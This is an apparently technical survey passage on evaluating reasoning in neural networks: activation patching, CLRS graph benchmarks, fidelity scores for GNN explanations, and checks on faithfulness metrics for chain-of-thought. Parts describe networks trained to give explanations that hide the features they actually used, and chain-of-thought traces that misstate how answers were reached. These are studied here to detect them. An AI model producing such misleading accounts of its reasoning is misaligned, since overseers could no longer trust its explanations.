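### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task, which is the pattern a useful test should produce. With this restriction, however, the evaluator may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. Researchers have found such variables in small networks, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example in a pretrained large language model, so this limitation may be minor in practice.

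Simple maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B and added to the rotation a linear map on just two dimensions. This let them control the tens digit much as the carrying algorithm predicts. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

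But removing those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. About 45% of two-digit additions involve a carry from the ones, so if the model relied on this variable, removing it should have caused far more errors. This is strong evidence that the model didn't rely on the variable, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

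This happened because the map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. Activations differ along the first depending on whether a sum has a carry, and moving them along the second raises or lowers the answer by 10. Patching uses the difference along the first to move the activations along the second, which makes the network seem to contain a carry variable. The researchers could make the same signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which no carrying algorithm would do. In another model, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can create such false matches.

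Testing the map on new inputs catches some errors. For example, the non-linear map for the gift task failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences. This test requires more varied data, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as new. A network might also follow the claimed procedure on only some inputs, and a strict split could then make a real mechanism look false. The test isn't enough by itself, because the false carry variable worked on held-out additions.

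An evaluator can also repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. If IIA is 95% on the trained network and 90% on the random one, the 95% is very weak evidence about what the network learned in training. This control roughly doubles the computation, and there is no agreed way to combine the two scores. It would probably also miss the false carry variable, because a random network has no direction that reliably moves answers by 10.

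A better control is to search the trained network for a procedure that it almost certainly doesn't use, such as the rule linking gender to verbs. If that search succeeds, then finding the hypothesized procedure is only weak evidence that the network uses it. Another useful check is to remove the supposed variable, which takes little extra work once the evaluator has found it. Arad and colleagues also call for more controls, because the more flexible maps in their competition could have learned the variables themselves instead of finding them in the network.

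None of these controls rules out a rival algorithm that makes the same predictions. The evaluator has to list the plausible rivals and choose pairs for which the algorithms' predictions differ, as they do with the source (7, 0, 2) in the three-number network.

### What is possible on frontier models

Patching requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can use it on open models, but only their developers can use it on the strongest closed ones. Even among open models, published work tends to use small ones. The main results of *Parasite Features* (November 2026), for example, come from models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

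Patching every connection separately takes at least one run per connection, which Mueller and colleagues found impractical as models grew. Faster methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would affect the output. These methods work well on the benchmark, but their results are approximations.

Long reasoning gives evaluators many more places to search for an intermediate value. If a model with 100 layers writes a solution of 10,000 tokens, it could hold the value at any of a million combinations of layer and token. Testing each combination with 1,000 pairs of inputs would take a billion runs. Evaluators have to narrow the search with a specific hypothesis, which they may not have for a long proof.

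As of 2026, evaluators can test a narrow claim, such as whether an open model uses a carried 1 when it adds two numbers. Developers can do similar work on their own larger models, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. None of these studies attempts the much bigger task of confirming the whole procedure behind a long solution from a frontier model. This kind of testing is most informative on small networks trained for one task, where the evaluator knows which algorithms could solve the task and can test them against each other.

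## Evaluating reasoning in graph models

Many of the small networks trained for a single task are graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads, and a graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node. Some of these networks learn to run textbook algorithms, so evaluators know the right intermediate values as well as the right answer. Others classify molecules or sentences. Nobody knows the right procedure for these tasks in advance, so evaluators have to rely on explanations of individual predictions.

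### Message passing on four nodes

A graph neural network works in rounds. In each round, every node v receives a message from each neighbor u, combines the messages, and updates its own state h:

m(u→v) = f(h_u, h_v, w_uv)

h_v′ = g(h_v, ⊕ m(u→v))

Here w_uv describes the edge between the two nodes, f and g are learned functions, and ⊕ is an operation that doesn't depend on the order of the neighbors, such as a sum or a maximum.

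This scheme is well suited to finding shortest paths. Take four towns, S, A, B and C, with roads S–A (1 km), S–B (4 km), A–B (2 km), A–C (5 km) and B–C (1 km). Each town stores the shortest distance from S found so far. The message along a road is the sender's distance plus the road's length, and the receiving town keeps the smallest of its current distance and the messages it receives.

| After round | S | A | B | C |
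|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

B's distance falls to 3 in round 2 because the route through A is shorter than the direct road. C's distance falls in round 3 as a result, and a fourth round would change nothing. This procedure is the Bellman-Ford algorithm. A neural network has to learn f and g from examples, and may learn functions that do something else.

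### Testing on larger graphs

An algorithm works on inputs of any size, so evaluators test these networks on larger graphs than they trained on. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test, CLRS-30, which is built from 30 textbook algorithms for sorting, searching, graphs, strings and geometry. Networks train on inputs with 16 nodes, and the test inputs have 64.

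CLRS also records the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. In the example above, the rows of the table are hints. The output is a pointer from each town to the previous town on its shortest route, so A points to S, B to A, and C to B. A network trained with hints has to predict both:

loss = output loss + Σ hint loss at step t

The evaluator can score the hints step by step in the same way, but the benchmark's published results count only the outputs. Veličković and colleagues also left out numerical outputs, so path lengths appear only among the hints. In the four-town example, a network that stopped after round 2 would get a perfect score because all three pointers are already right, even though C's distance is still 5 instead of 4.

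In 2022 a plain message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly all the algorithms at 16 nodes but averaged 45% at 64 nodes, where the best of the five networks tested averaged 51%. Networks have since almost closed the gap between the two sizes. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.0% for a network that keeps a state for every pair of nodes, compared with 96.6% for FloydNet, the previous best. Choosing a suitable version of the network for each task raised the average to 98.0%, though Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results.

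These scores mostly count individual predictions, like the share of correct cells in a Sudoku. A network that got each of 64 pointers right 97% of the time, independently, would solve only 14% of graphs completely. Some of the remaining errors come from the training data. For example, small training graphs rarely contain some of the cases that matter for finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Mohsenvand added small graphs on which saved copies of the network disagreed, and the score on this task rose from 90.0% to 97.1%.

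Mohsenvand's network was trained without hints. *FloydNet* (2026) reports that hints helped on six tasks but not on most of the others. When its networks were trained on graphs with 16 nodes and tested on graphs with 160, the version without hints was better at finding shortest paths. The most accurate networks are therefore often not trained to follow the textbook steps, and we can't tell from their scores whether they do.

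### When the output is right and the steps are not

Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and moves each to the left until it fits. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS network on this algorithm and found that it learned the output while its hint predictions stayed inaccurate. They then decoded the network's internal state partway through each run, as if the run had finished. Of 64 lists with 16 items each, 32 came out fully sorted at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort itself would not have finished any of these lists before step 14.

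The network was clearly not following insertion sort, but that doesn't make its method bad. It can compare all the items at once, so it doesn't need to move them one by one. The decoding shows only that the sorted order was available early. Evaluators would need activation patching to find out how the network used it. The loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the original benchmark's training run, so the hint predictions might have improved later.

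Mylonas and Spyropoulos also built a network that does follow insertion sort. It stores each item's role in the algorithm as one of six fixed states and receives the result of every comparison as an input. After training on lists of 16 items, it got every state and every output right on lists of 64 and 128. But without an extra training signal for the end of each insertion, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

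An intermediate state that differs from the reference is a more serious error if it is also false. Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a source, reaching nodes one edge away at step 1, two edges away at step 2, and so on. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 copies of a network on this task. Six of them reproduced every hint, or intermediate state, on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and dense. One of the six was exact up to step 15 but began marking nodes as reached too early at step 16. By step 17 it had marked every node, although some were still many edges away.

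On a connected graph, the final set of reached nodes is right even when this happens. A program that marks every node at the first step also ends with the right set, but on random graphs with 800 nodes it gets only about 26% of the parent pointers right. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore measure an exact-timing radius:

radius = the largest d such that, at every distance up to d, at least 95% of nodes are marked at the right step

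They traced the failure to the number of neighbors each node has, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need. When they fixed this input at a typical value, without retraining, every copy became exact on all 21 test sets. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also removed the failures. The original training graphs could not have exposed the problem, because 99% of them were at most five edges deep.

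The usual test sets also seldom expose this failure. In the benchmark's own networks, which don't receive the number of neighbors, a similar failure began at step 18 or later. Only one test set was deep enough for every graph to reach step 18. Evaluators who report accuracy on larger graphs should also report the graphs' depth and density.

### Tasks with several correct answers

If the road from A to C were 3 km long instead of 5, the routes S–A–C and S–A–B–C would both be 4 km, so C could point to either A or B. Like the maze benchmark, CLRS stores only one answer. Its algorithms break ties by choosing the node with the smaller position number. The network receives these numbers, so it can learn this rule, but it scores lower if it chooses the other route.

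An evaluator can accept both routes by checking the answer itself. A pointer from v to p is correct if

d(p) + w(p, v) = d(v)

where d is the true distance from S. For C, both A (1 + 3) and B (3 + 1) pass. If all roads have positive lengths, a set of pointers that passes this test gives a shortest route to every town.

For some tasks, the evaluator has to check the whole answer at once. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can before turning back. In a triangle of nodes a, b and c, a search from a can go a–b–c or a–c–b. If a network takes b's parent from the first search and c's parent from the second, both nodes point to a, and no depth-first search would produce that result.

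*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) runs classical algorithms many times with random tie-breaking and trains networks on the resulting spread of solutions. It then scores the networks' solutions for both correctness and diversity. These scores need to stay separate because a network that always returns the same valid solution would score perfectly on correctness despite having no diversity.

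### Scoring an explanation

When there is no reference algorithm, evaluators usually ask which parts of the graph mattered to a prediction. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an early method for finding them. Most such methods return a subgraph R of the input graph G, and two scores test it by deleting edges. If P(y | G) is the probability that the network gives to label y,

Fid+ = P(y | G) − P(y | G without R)

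Fid− = P(y | G) − P(y | R alone)

Evaluators average fidelity plus (Fid+) and fidelity minus (Fid−) over many graphs. A high Fid+ suggests that the explanation was necessary, because the prediction changes without it. A Fid− near 0 suggests that the explanation was sufficient, because the prediction holds when only the explanation remains. Some studies report the difference, FidΔ = Fid+ − Fid−.

Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Stability is how little the explanation changes after a small, irrelevant change to the graph. To measure agreement with the correct explanation, researchers need graphs for which they already know it, so they usually build graphs around a planted pattern that determines the label. They then check whether the method gives the planted edges higher importance scores than the other edges.

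In this invented example, a network gives a molecule with 20 bonds a 0.90 probability of causing mutations. The explanation consists of four bonds. Two of them belong to a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens), which researchers treat as the true cause.

| Measure | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity plus | Without the four bonds, the probability is 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
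| Fidelity minus | With only the four bonds, it is 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Difference | | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |
| Sparsity | The explanation uses 4 of 20 bonds | 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 |
| Stability | After an extra atom is attached, three of the four bonds stay and one is replaced | 3 shared / 5 in total = 0.60 |
| Agreement | The nitro bonds rank first and third of the 20 | 35/36 = 0.97 |

The agreement score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted bond outranks a randomly chosen other bond. The planted bond ranks higher in all but one of the 2 × 18 = 36 pairs.

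A good explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. If the molecule had two nitro groups and either was enough for the prediction, deleting one would change nothing, so an explanation containing only that group would be sufficient but have a fidelity plus near 0. Fidelity also ignores the size of the explanation. An explanation that contains the whole graph has a perfect fidelity minus of 0, so fidelity scores mean little unless sparsity is reported with them.

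The names of these measures aren't standard either. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the same two ideas comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes fidelity minus as removing the most important edges one by one, where a faster drop is better. This is nearly the opposite of the definition above, so readers have to check the formula before comparing results.

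### Cutting edges makes strange graphs

The fidelity scores are reliable only if the network's predictions are still meaningful after the evaluator removes part of the graph. A network trained on whole molecules has not been trained on two bonds in isolation. If its prediction changes when it is given only those bonds, the missing bonds may have mattered, or the network may just respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar input.

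A simple check is to delete the same number of bonds at random. If that lowered the probability in the example from 0.90 to 0.60, up to 0.30 of the 0.55 drop might not depend on which bonds were deleted.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed deleting fewer edges at a time. Their fidelity plus deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, and their fidelity minus keeps the whole explanation and retains each other edge with probability α₂. Both average the result over many random samples. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original scores. The researchers set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, so most samples stay close to the original graph. With four bonds in the explanation, only 34% of the samples for fidelity plus lose any of them. The scores are therefore small, and more useful for comparing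 explanations than for judging a single one.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged planted explanations by known amounts. Fidelity plus should fall steadily as the damage grows, which would give a rank correlation of −1. For one network on real molecules, the correlation was −0.19 for the original score and −1.00 for the robust one. The robust score's correlation was at or near −1 in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, both versions ranked more damaged explanations higher.

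Other repairs change the graphs or the network. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods that build realistic substitute graphs around an explanation. It also trains a second network that can handle partly weakened edges. The second network may behave differently from the original, so the evaluator also has to check that the two agree.

### The planted explanation may not be the one the network used

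Zheng and colleagues' test assumes that the network relied on the planted pattern. An accurate network may have used something else that occurs alongside it, as with the pencil forecaster and the school year. An explanation that correctly identified that other feature would score badly on agreement.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) bases its main results on agreement with human annotations, because fidelity scores rely on unfamiliar graphs and favor explanations with unnecessary parts. Those are real problems, especially for fidelity plus, which tests the network on what remains of a graph after the explanation is removed, a kind of input it never trained on. But agreement measures whether an explanation looks right to people, and an explanation that looks right can still misrepresent how the network made its prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues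 (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, trained networks to produce explanations very close to the human ones while relying on features that the explanations left out.

### Networks that explain themselves

Azzolin and colleagues studied self-explaining networks, in which an extractor picks a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone. The explanation may still not show what the network used, because the extractor sees the whole graph and can encode the label in its choice of subgraph.

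In their example, the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then picks the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier answers "more blue" when it receives the violet node. The network is always right, and its explanations never include a red or blue node.

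The researchers proved that for several popular designs such a network can be optimal, so training does not penalize it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) suggests that explanations should at least reveal something about the network beyond the label it predicted, but the colored nodes reveal only that label.

Fidelity minus can fail to detect this trick. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. If the evaluator keeps only the green node, the extractor counts zero red and zero blue nodes and picks green again. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation appears sufficient. Robust fidelity also fails to detect the trick, because it deletes edges and the network only counts nodes.

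Azzolin and colleagues' own measure, the extension sufficiency test (EST), tries many graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

EST = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

where f is the whole network and d is the difference between two predictions. Adding a single blue node to the green one is enough to change the prediction and expose the explanation.

The researchers trained networks to give false explanations and counted how many of these each measure rejected. An ideal measure would reject them all. These are the results for one design, GSAT, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

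| Task | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15% | 12% | 11% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 38% | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 5% | 21% | 70% | 94% |
| Sentences | 19% | 51% | 14% | 62% |

False explanations also appeared without such manipulation. A design called SMGNN, trained in the usual way but with settings that favored small explanations, classified digits with 87% accuracy while giving background pixels as the explanation. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT's explanations correctly showed the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them.

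EST can reject a faithful explanation because one of the partial graphs was strange, a problem that robust fidelity tries to avoid. It also can't detect unnecessary parts. On sentences, the normally trained GSAT gave the entire graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations. A low EST score is therefore good evidence only when the explanation is also small.

### Graphs written as text

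Language models receive a graph as text, so their input includes the names and order of the nodes as well as the connections. Their answers can therefore change when the nodes are renamed or reordered, whereas renumbering the nodes doesn't affect a message-passing network unless the numbers are among its inputs. The wording can vary too, and a model should give the same answer whether a road appears as "(S, A, 1)" or as "a one-kilometre road joins S and A".

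The way a graph is encoded often affects a model's performance. *Surface Cues Over Structure* (Roy and Saifuddin, 2026) cites a 2023 study, *Talk like a Graph*, which found that the choice of encoding alone shifted performance by 4.8% to 61.8%. The size of the effect varies between models, and the models tested are now old. But any test that uses a single encoding measures the effect of that encoding as well as the model's reasoning, so evaluators should give the model each graph in several encodings and report how much its performance varies.

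Another option is to let the language model read the sentences and leave the reasoning to a graph network. Mohsenvand did this with statements about family relationships and questions such as whether one person is another's ancestor. After training on at most 16 statements, the combined system answered every question correctly with 1,000 statements, while the language model's accuracy alone fell to 44%. Testing on larger graphs cannot establish that a network is correct for any number of statements, but Mohsenvand could prove this for the 23 trained graph layers that had learned the task, provided that the family relationships contain no loops and the language model reads the sentences correctly.

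Roy and Saifuddin asked whether language models use the connections in a graph or just react to the names of its nodes. They used brain scans from 768 people, 280 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each graph had 116 brain regions and 667 connections between regions whose activity rose and fell together. Six models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to say whether each person had ADHD. The researchers varied whether the text named the regions and whether it gave each connection's raw strength or its strength relative to the group.

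A program that always answers "no ADHD" would be right 63.5% of the time. Qwen2.5 reached 63.7% accuracy in one condition but identified only 1.1% of the people with ADHD. Balanced accuracy stayed between 46% and 53% for every model in every condition, which is close to chance.

How the graph was written still changed the answers a great deal. Replacing raw strengths with relative ones raised the share of people with ADHD whom Llama identified from 19% to 93%, but lowered the share of healthy people it classified correctly from 83% to 5%. Adding region names also changed several models' predictions, but in different directions, so the results don't show that the models relied on a shared association between certain regions and ADHD.

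The researchers also gave the models lists of each person's 20 most connected brain regions and replaced five or ten regions in each list. Replacements from networks linked to ADHD had a significantly different effect from random replacements in only five of 36 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two.

This is good evidence that the models could not diagnose ADHD from these graphs, but weaker evidence that they can't reason about connections. Roy and Saifuddin didn't train an ordinary classifier on the same data, so the graphs may contain too little information for anyone to make the diagnosis. The best model, Luna, did well on questions about the graph itself. It correctly named the most connected regions for 77% of people and the most connected pairs of brain networks for 98%, where a list counted as correct if at least 60% of it matched.

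The written justifications were inconsistent, though the researchers checked only ten people per model. DeepSeek treated the same connection within one of the brain's attention networks as a sign of health in one person and of ADHD in another. A clearer test would use made-up graphs in which a known pattern of connections determines the diagnosis, then change the connections and the region names separately.

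## Checking whether a measure adds anything to accuracy

Made-up data with a known pattern can test a measure of reasoning as well as a model. A new score might be accuracy under another name, or mostly noise, and its formula often doesn't reveal which. An evaluator can check by asking four questions:

1. Does the score stay about the same when someone measures the same models again?
2. Does it differ from accuracy?
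3. Does it detect faults that the evaluator already knows about?
4. Does it predict later failures better than accuracy alone?

The first question affects the second, because random error makes any score look different from accuracy. A score's reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same models, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

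Suppose the true correlation between a coherence score and accuracy is 0.9, but the coherence score has a reliability of only 0.4, while accuracy has 0.95. Measurement error will reduce the observed correlation to about 0.55, and an evaluator could take this as evidence that coherence is a separate quality. By that standard, random numbers would seem even more separate, because their expected correlation with accuracy is zero.

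### Six scores for seven models

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) present RQEval, a set of six scores for language models. They tested seven models, from the small Phi-2 to Claude Haiku 4.5, on 975 items: school maths problems, multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions that need several steps, and problems they wrote themselves. Their conclusions about how the scores are related changed greatly between the first preprint and the revision.

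| Score | What it measures | Correlation with correctness, first preprint | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of right answers | – | – |
| Consistency | How often pairs of runs agree, out of three runs | 0.160 | 0.928 |
| Robustness | Share of reworded questions still answered correctly | 0.783 | 0.627 |
| Local coherence | How rarely neighboring steps contradict each other | −0.172 | −0.083 |
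| Efficiency | Correctness combined with brevity | 0.787 | 0.917 |
| Stability | How similar the traces from three runs are in meaning | 0.427 | 0.573 |

Six scores make 15 pairs. The first preprint reported 11 of them as independent, meaning that their correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5. This definition is generous, since three of the 11 correlations were statistically significant. In the revision, only six pairs fall within those limits, and five of the six involve local coherence.

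Most of the change came from fixes to the scoring. The first version of the consistency score compared the full text of the responses, so two runs that both answered "yes" in different words could count as disagreeing. The revision extracts the answer first and uses it for several of the scores. This also changed accuracy, which fell from 83.0% to 71.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

Comparing the consistency score with chance would have shown that it was faulty. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would agree with itself half the time and score 0.5, but in the first preprint all seven models scored lower, between 0.333 and 0.449. Even the repaired score needs a correction for chance. GPT-4o-mini had similar scores on the yes-or-no questions (0.531) and the school maths problems (0.567), although two random numerical answers would almost never agree. Correcting for chance in the same way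 as Cohen's kappa reduces the yes-or-no score to about 0.06.

### Holding correctness fixed

Two of the high correlations follow partly from the formulas. RQEval tests robustness only on questions that the model first got right. Efficiency is 0 for a wrong answer, and for a right one it is

2(1 − T) / (2 − T)

where T is the length of the response on a scale from 0 to 1. A right answer of medium length (T = 0.5) scores 0.67. A model's average efficiency can therefore never exceed its accuracy. In the revision, T also depends on the shortest and longest responses from the same model, so a model that doubled the length of everything it wrote would keep the same efficiency score.

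Robustness and efficiency correlate at 0.566, but both also rise with correctness. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores are related once a third is held fixed. Writing R for robustness, E for efficiency and C for correctness,

r(R, E | C) = (r_RE − r_RC·r_EC) / √((1 − r_RC²)(1 − r_EC²))

= (0.566 − 0.627 × 0.917) / √((1 − 0.627²)(1 − 0.917²)) = −0.029

Among models with the same accuracy, the more robust ones would not tend to be more efficient. Şenol and colleagues found the same for consistency and efficiency, whose link weakened from 0.874 to 0.153 when accuracy was held constant, and for consistency and robustness, whose link weakened from 0.634 to 0.179.

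Robustness itself may not be redundant. Correctness accounts for 39% of the variation in robustness (the square of their correlation), compared with 86% of the variation in consistency. The other 61% could be noise or real information. The same calculation leaves a correlation of about 0.44 between robustness and stability, which hints at real information.

All these figures come from 28 data points, one for each model on each benchmark, and the points aren't independent. Pooling the benchmarks is also questionable because consistency means something different on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between coherence and correctness runs from −0.435 to 0.291, so even the apparent independence of coherence from correctness is uncertain.

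### The score that stayed apart

Local coherence had no statistically significant correlation with any other score, and Şenol and colleagues treat it as their clearest source of new information. But it only measures whether each step contradicts the one before it, as judged by a small language model. It will miss a contradiction between steps 1 and 5, as well as steps that are false or irrelevant. A one-sentence response gets a perfect score.

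A model can score high on coherence and low on accuracy, as Phi-2 did. In the first preprint, it had the highest coherence of the seven models (0.869) but got fewer than half of the answers right. In the revision, it came last under six of the seven weightings, yet scored 0.974 for coherence on the yes-or-no questions, where its accuracy was 52.4%. A weak model can easily avoid contradicting itself by writing short or repetitive traces. To show that the coherence score measures something useful, and not just something different from accuracy, someone would have to plant errors in sound traces and check whether the score falls.

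### Accuracy in disguise

Correcting a score can easily turn it into a measure of accuracy, as an older argument about faithfulness shows. Lanham and colleagues had scored a model's reasoning as less faithful the more often the model gave the same answer with and without a written trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated the measurement on three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) and noticed a flaw. Some weak models prefer a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, and a model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a trace, whatever the trace contains.

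They corrected for this by shuffling the options and counting how often the model picks the same letter again:

normalized score = (same answer with and without a trace) / (same letter after shuffling)

The score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy before the correction (R² = 0.025), but the correction raised R² to 0.740. The researchers concluded that the rate at which answers change is too crude a measure of faithfulness, and they disputed that a more accurate model must have less faithful traces.

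But the correction itself probably creates much of that link. Take three imaginary models on questions with four options.

| Model | Same answer with and without a trace | Same letter after shuffling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The third model still picks the right option after it moves, so its answer keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time. Normalizing divides by that rate, so a model that knows the answer gets a higher score. The title's charge of disguised accuracy is fair for the normalized score but much less so for the original, which has other faults.

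### Wrong answers and unfaithful traces

These models are now old, and later work has moved from comparing models to judging single traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used 1,303 traces, from four models, that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. It compared several measures with a rule that flags every wrong answer without using the trace.

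The rule correctly flags 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) and correctly passes 682 of the 963 faithful ones (71%). That gives an AUC of about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. None of the purpose-built measures beat the rule, and only a language model acting as a judge, without access to the reference answer, did.

The researchers then looked at right and wrong answers separately. Within each group accuracy is constant, so it can't help a measure.

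| Signal | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Number of steps | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Effect of removing steps, as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The judge's results cover all the labeled traces, but the results for the number of steps and step removal cover only 633 of them. The judge clearly provides information that accuracy doesn't, though less on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful traces were.

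Step removal, which treats a trace as faithful if deleting a step changes the probability of the answer, did worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out the missing step again, while a model that built an argument around a given answer can't. Flipping the sign raises the AUC to 0.65, but the need to flip it means that step removal doesn't measure what its designers intended.

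The labels may also be biased, because the annotators could probably see whether each answer was right and may have judged wrong answers more harshly. In an earlier set of labels, used in the paper that introduced the benchmark, only 52% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. The 69% figure could therefore change again, which would change how well the simple rule performs.

### Explanations with a known status

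An evaluator who controls the model's reasons doesn't need human labels. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited two copies of a model so that they gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy receives the false fact that the capital of France is Berlin, and the other that it is London. Both should answer "no" when asked if Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. Accuracy can't distinguish these two cases, because both copies give the same answer.

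A faithfulness measure's score is its diagnosticity, an idea from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Given pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, diagnosticity is the share in which the measure rates the faithful one higher, so guessing gives 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The measures included Lanham's tests, which cut the reasoning trace, insert mistakes into it, reword it or replace it with dots.

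No measure was statistically significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. Rewording came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, but only five of those results were significant. Replacing the explanation with dots scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma. On questions that needed several facts, no measure was significantly better than guessing.

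Two details of the design make the results look worse than they are. A tie counts as a failure, so a yes-or-no measure that gives both explanations the same verdict scores 0 instead of 0.5. On Qwen's fact-checking task, the test with dots scored 0.008 in its yes-or-no form but 0.824 when the researchers used the change in probability. The edits also seem to have failed on the task with city and country analogies. The supposedly faithful explanation should have been more likely under the edited model, but it was in fewer than half of the pairs. Even without that task, these widely used measures do poorly. The explanations were mostly short and artificial, though, so the results may not carry over to long traces.

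### Features of traces that end in right answers

Some researchers want a measure that correlates with accuracy because it could help when no reference answer is available. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a trace that predict whether its answer is right. Hard questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes, so a plain correlation would be misleading. To account for this, they collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, subtracted the question's average from every value, and correlated the resulting differences.

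Shorter traces were more often right, as were those that spent less text on checking earlier steps, with some exceptions. The best predictor was the failed-step fraction:

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

If a trace has 20 steps and five belong to attempts that the model abandoned, its fraction of abandoned steps is 0.25. Lower fractions were associated with correct answers for all ten models, in both maths and science. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, marked the abandoned steps without seeing the reference answers.

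Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction from 64 traces raised accuracy on a maths competition by roughly 5–13% compared with choosing one at random. A majority vote over the 64 answers would have been a harder baseline to beat. The researchers also took traces that ended in wrong answers, cut out one failed attempt, and let the model continue. The success rate rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, for example from 9.7% to 23.8% when they removed DeepSeek R1's last failed attempt.

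This is fairly good evidence that abandoned attempts do harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All the edited traces were known failures, and restarting a failed trace from an earlier point may help regardless of what text was deleted. Removing successful passages of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from restarting alone.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labeled 15,282 traces from 15 small models for behaviors such as planning and self-correction. For each behavior b they calculated its lift:

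lift(b) = P(right answer | b present) − P(right answer | b absent)

Models trained to reason at length expressed uncertainty and corrected themselves much more often than comparable models without this training. Yet in language models, expressing uncertainty had a lift of −14 percentage points and self-correction had a lift of only +12. Traces whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for other traces. This lift of +80 points was one of the largest.

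That gap is suspiciously large. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the correct answer while labeling, so it could easily call a confident solution overconfident because it knew the solution's answer was wrong. The label would then partly measure accuracy. Similarly, showing physics graders an answer changed which steps they marked as false. When several traces for the same question were compared, well-matched confidence still had advantages of 31 and 52 points. This comparison rules out differences in difficulty, but not the effect of showing the judge the answer. To rule that out, the judge would have to label the traces again without the answers.

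### Two readings of a high correlation

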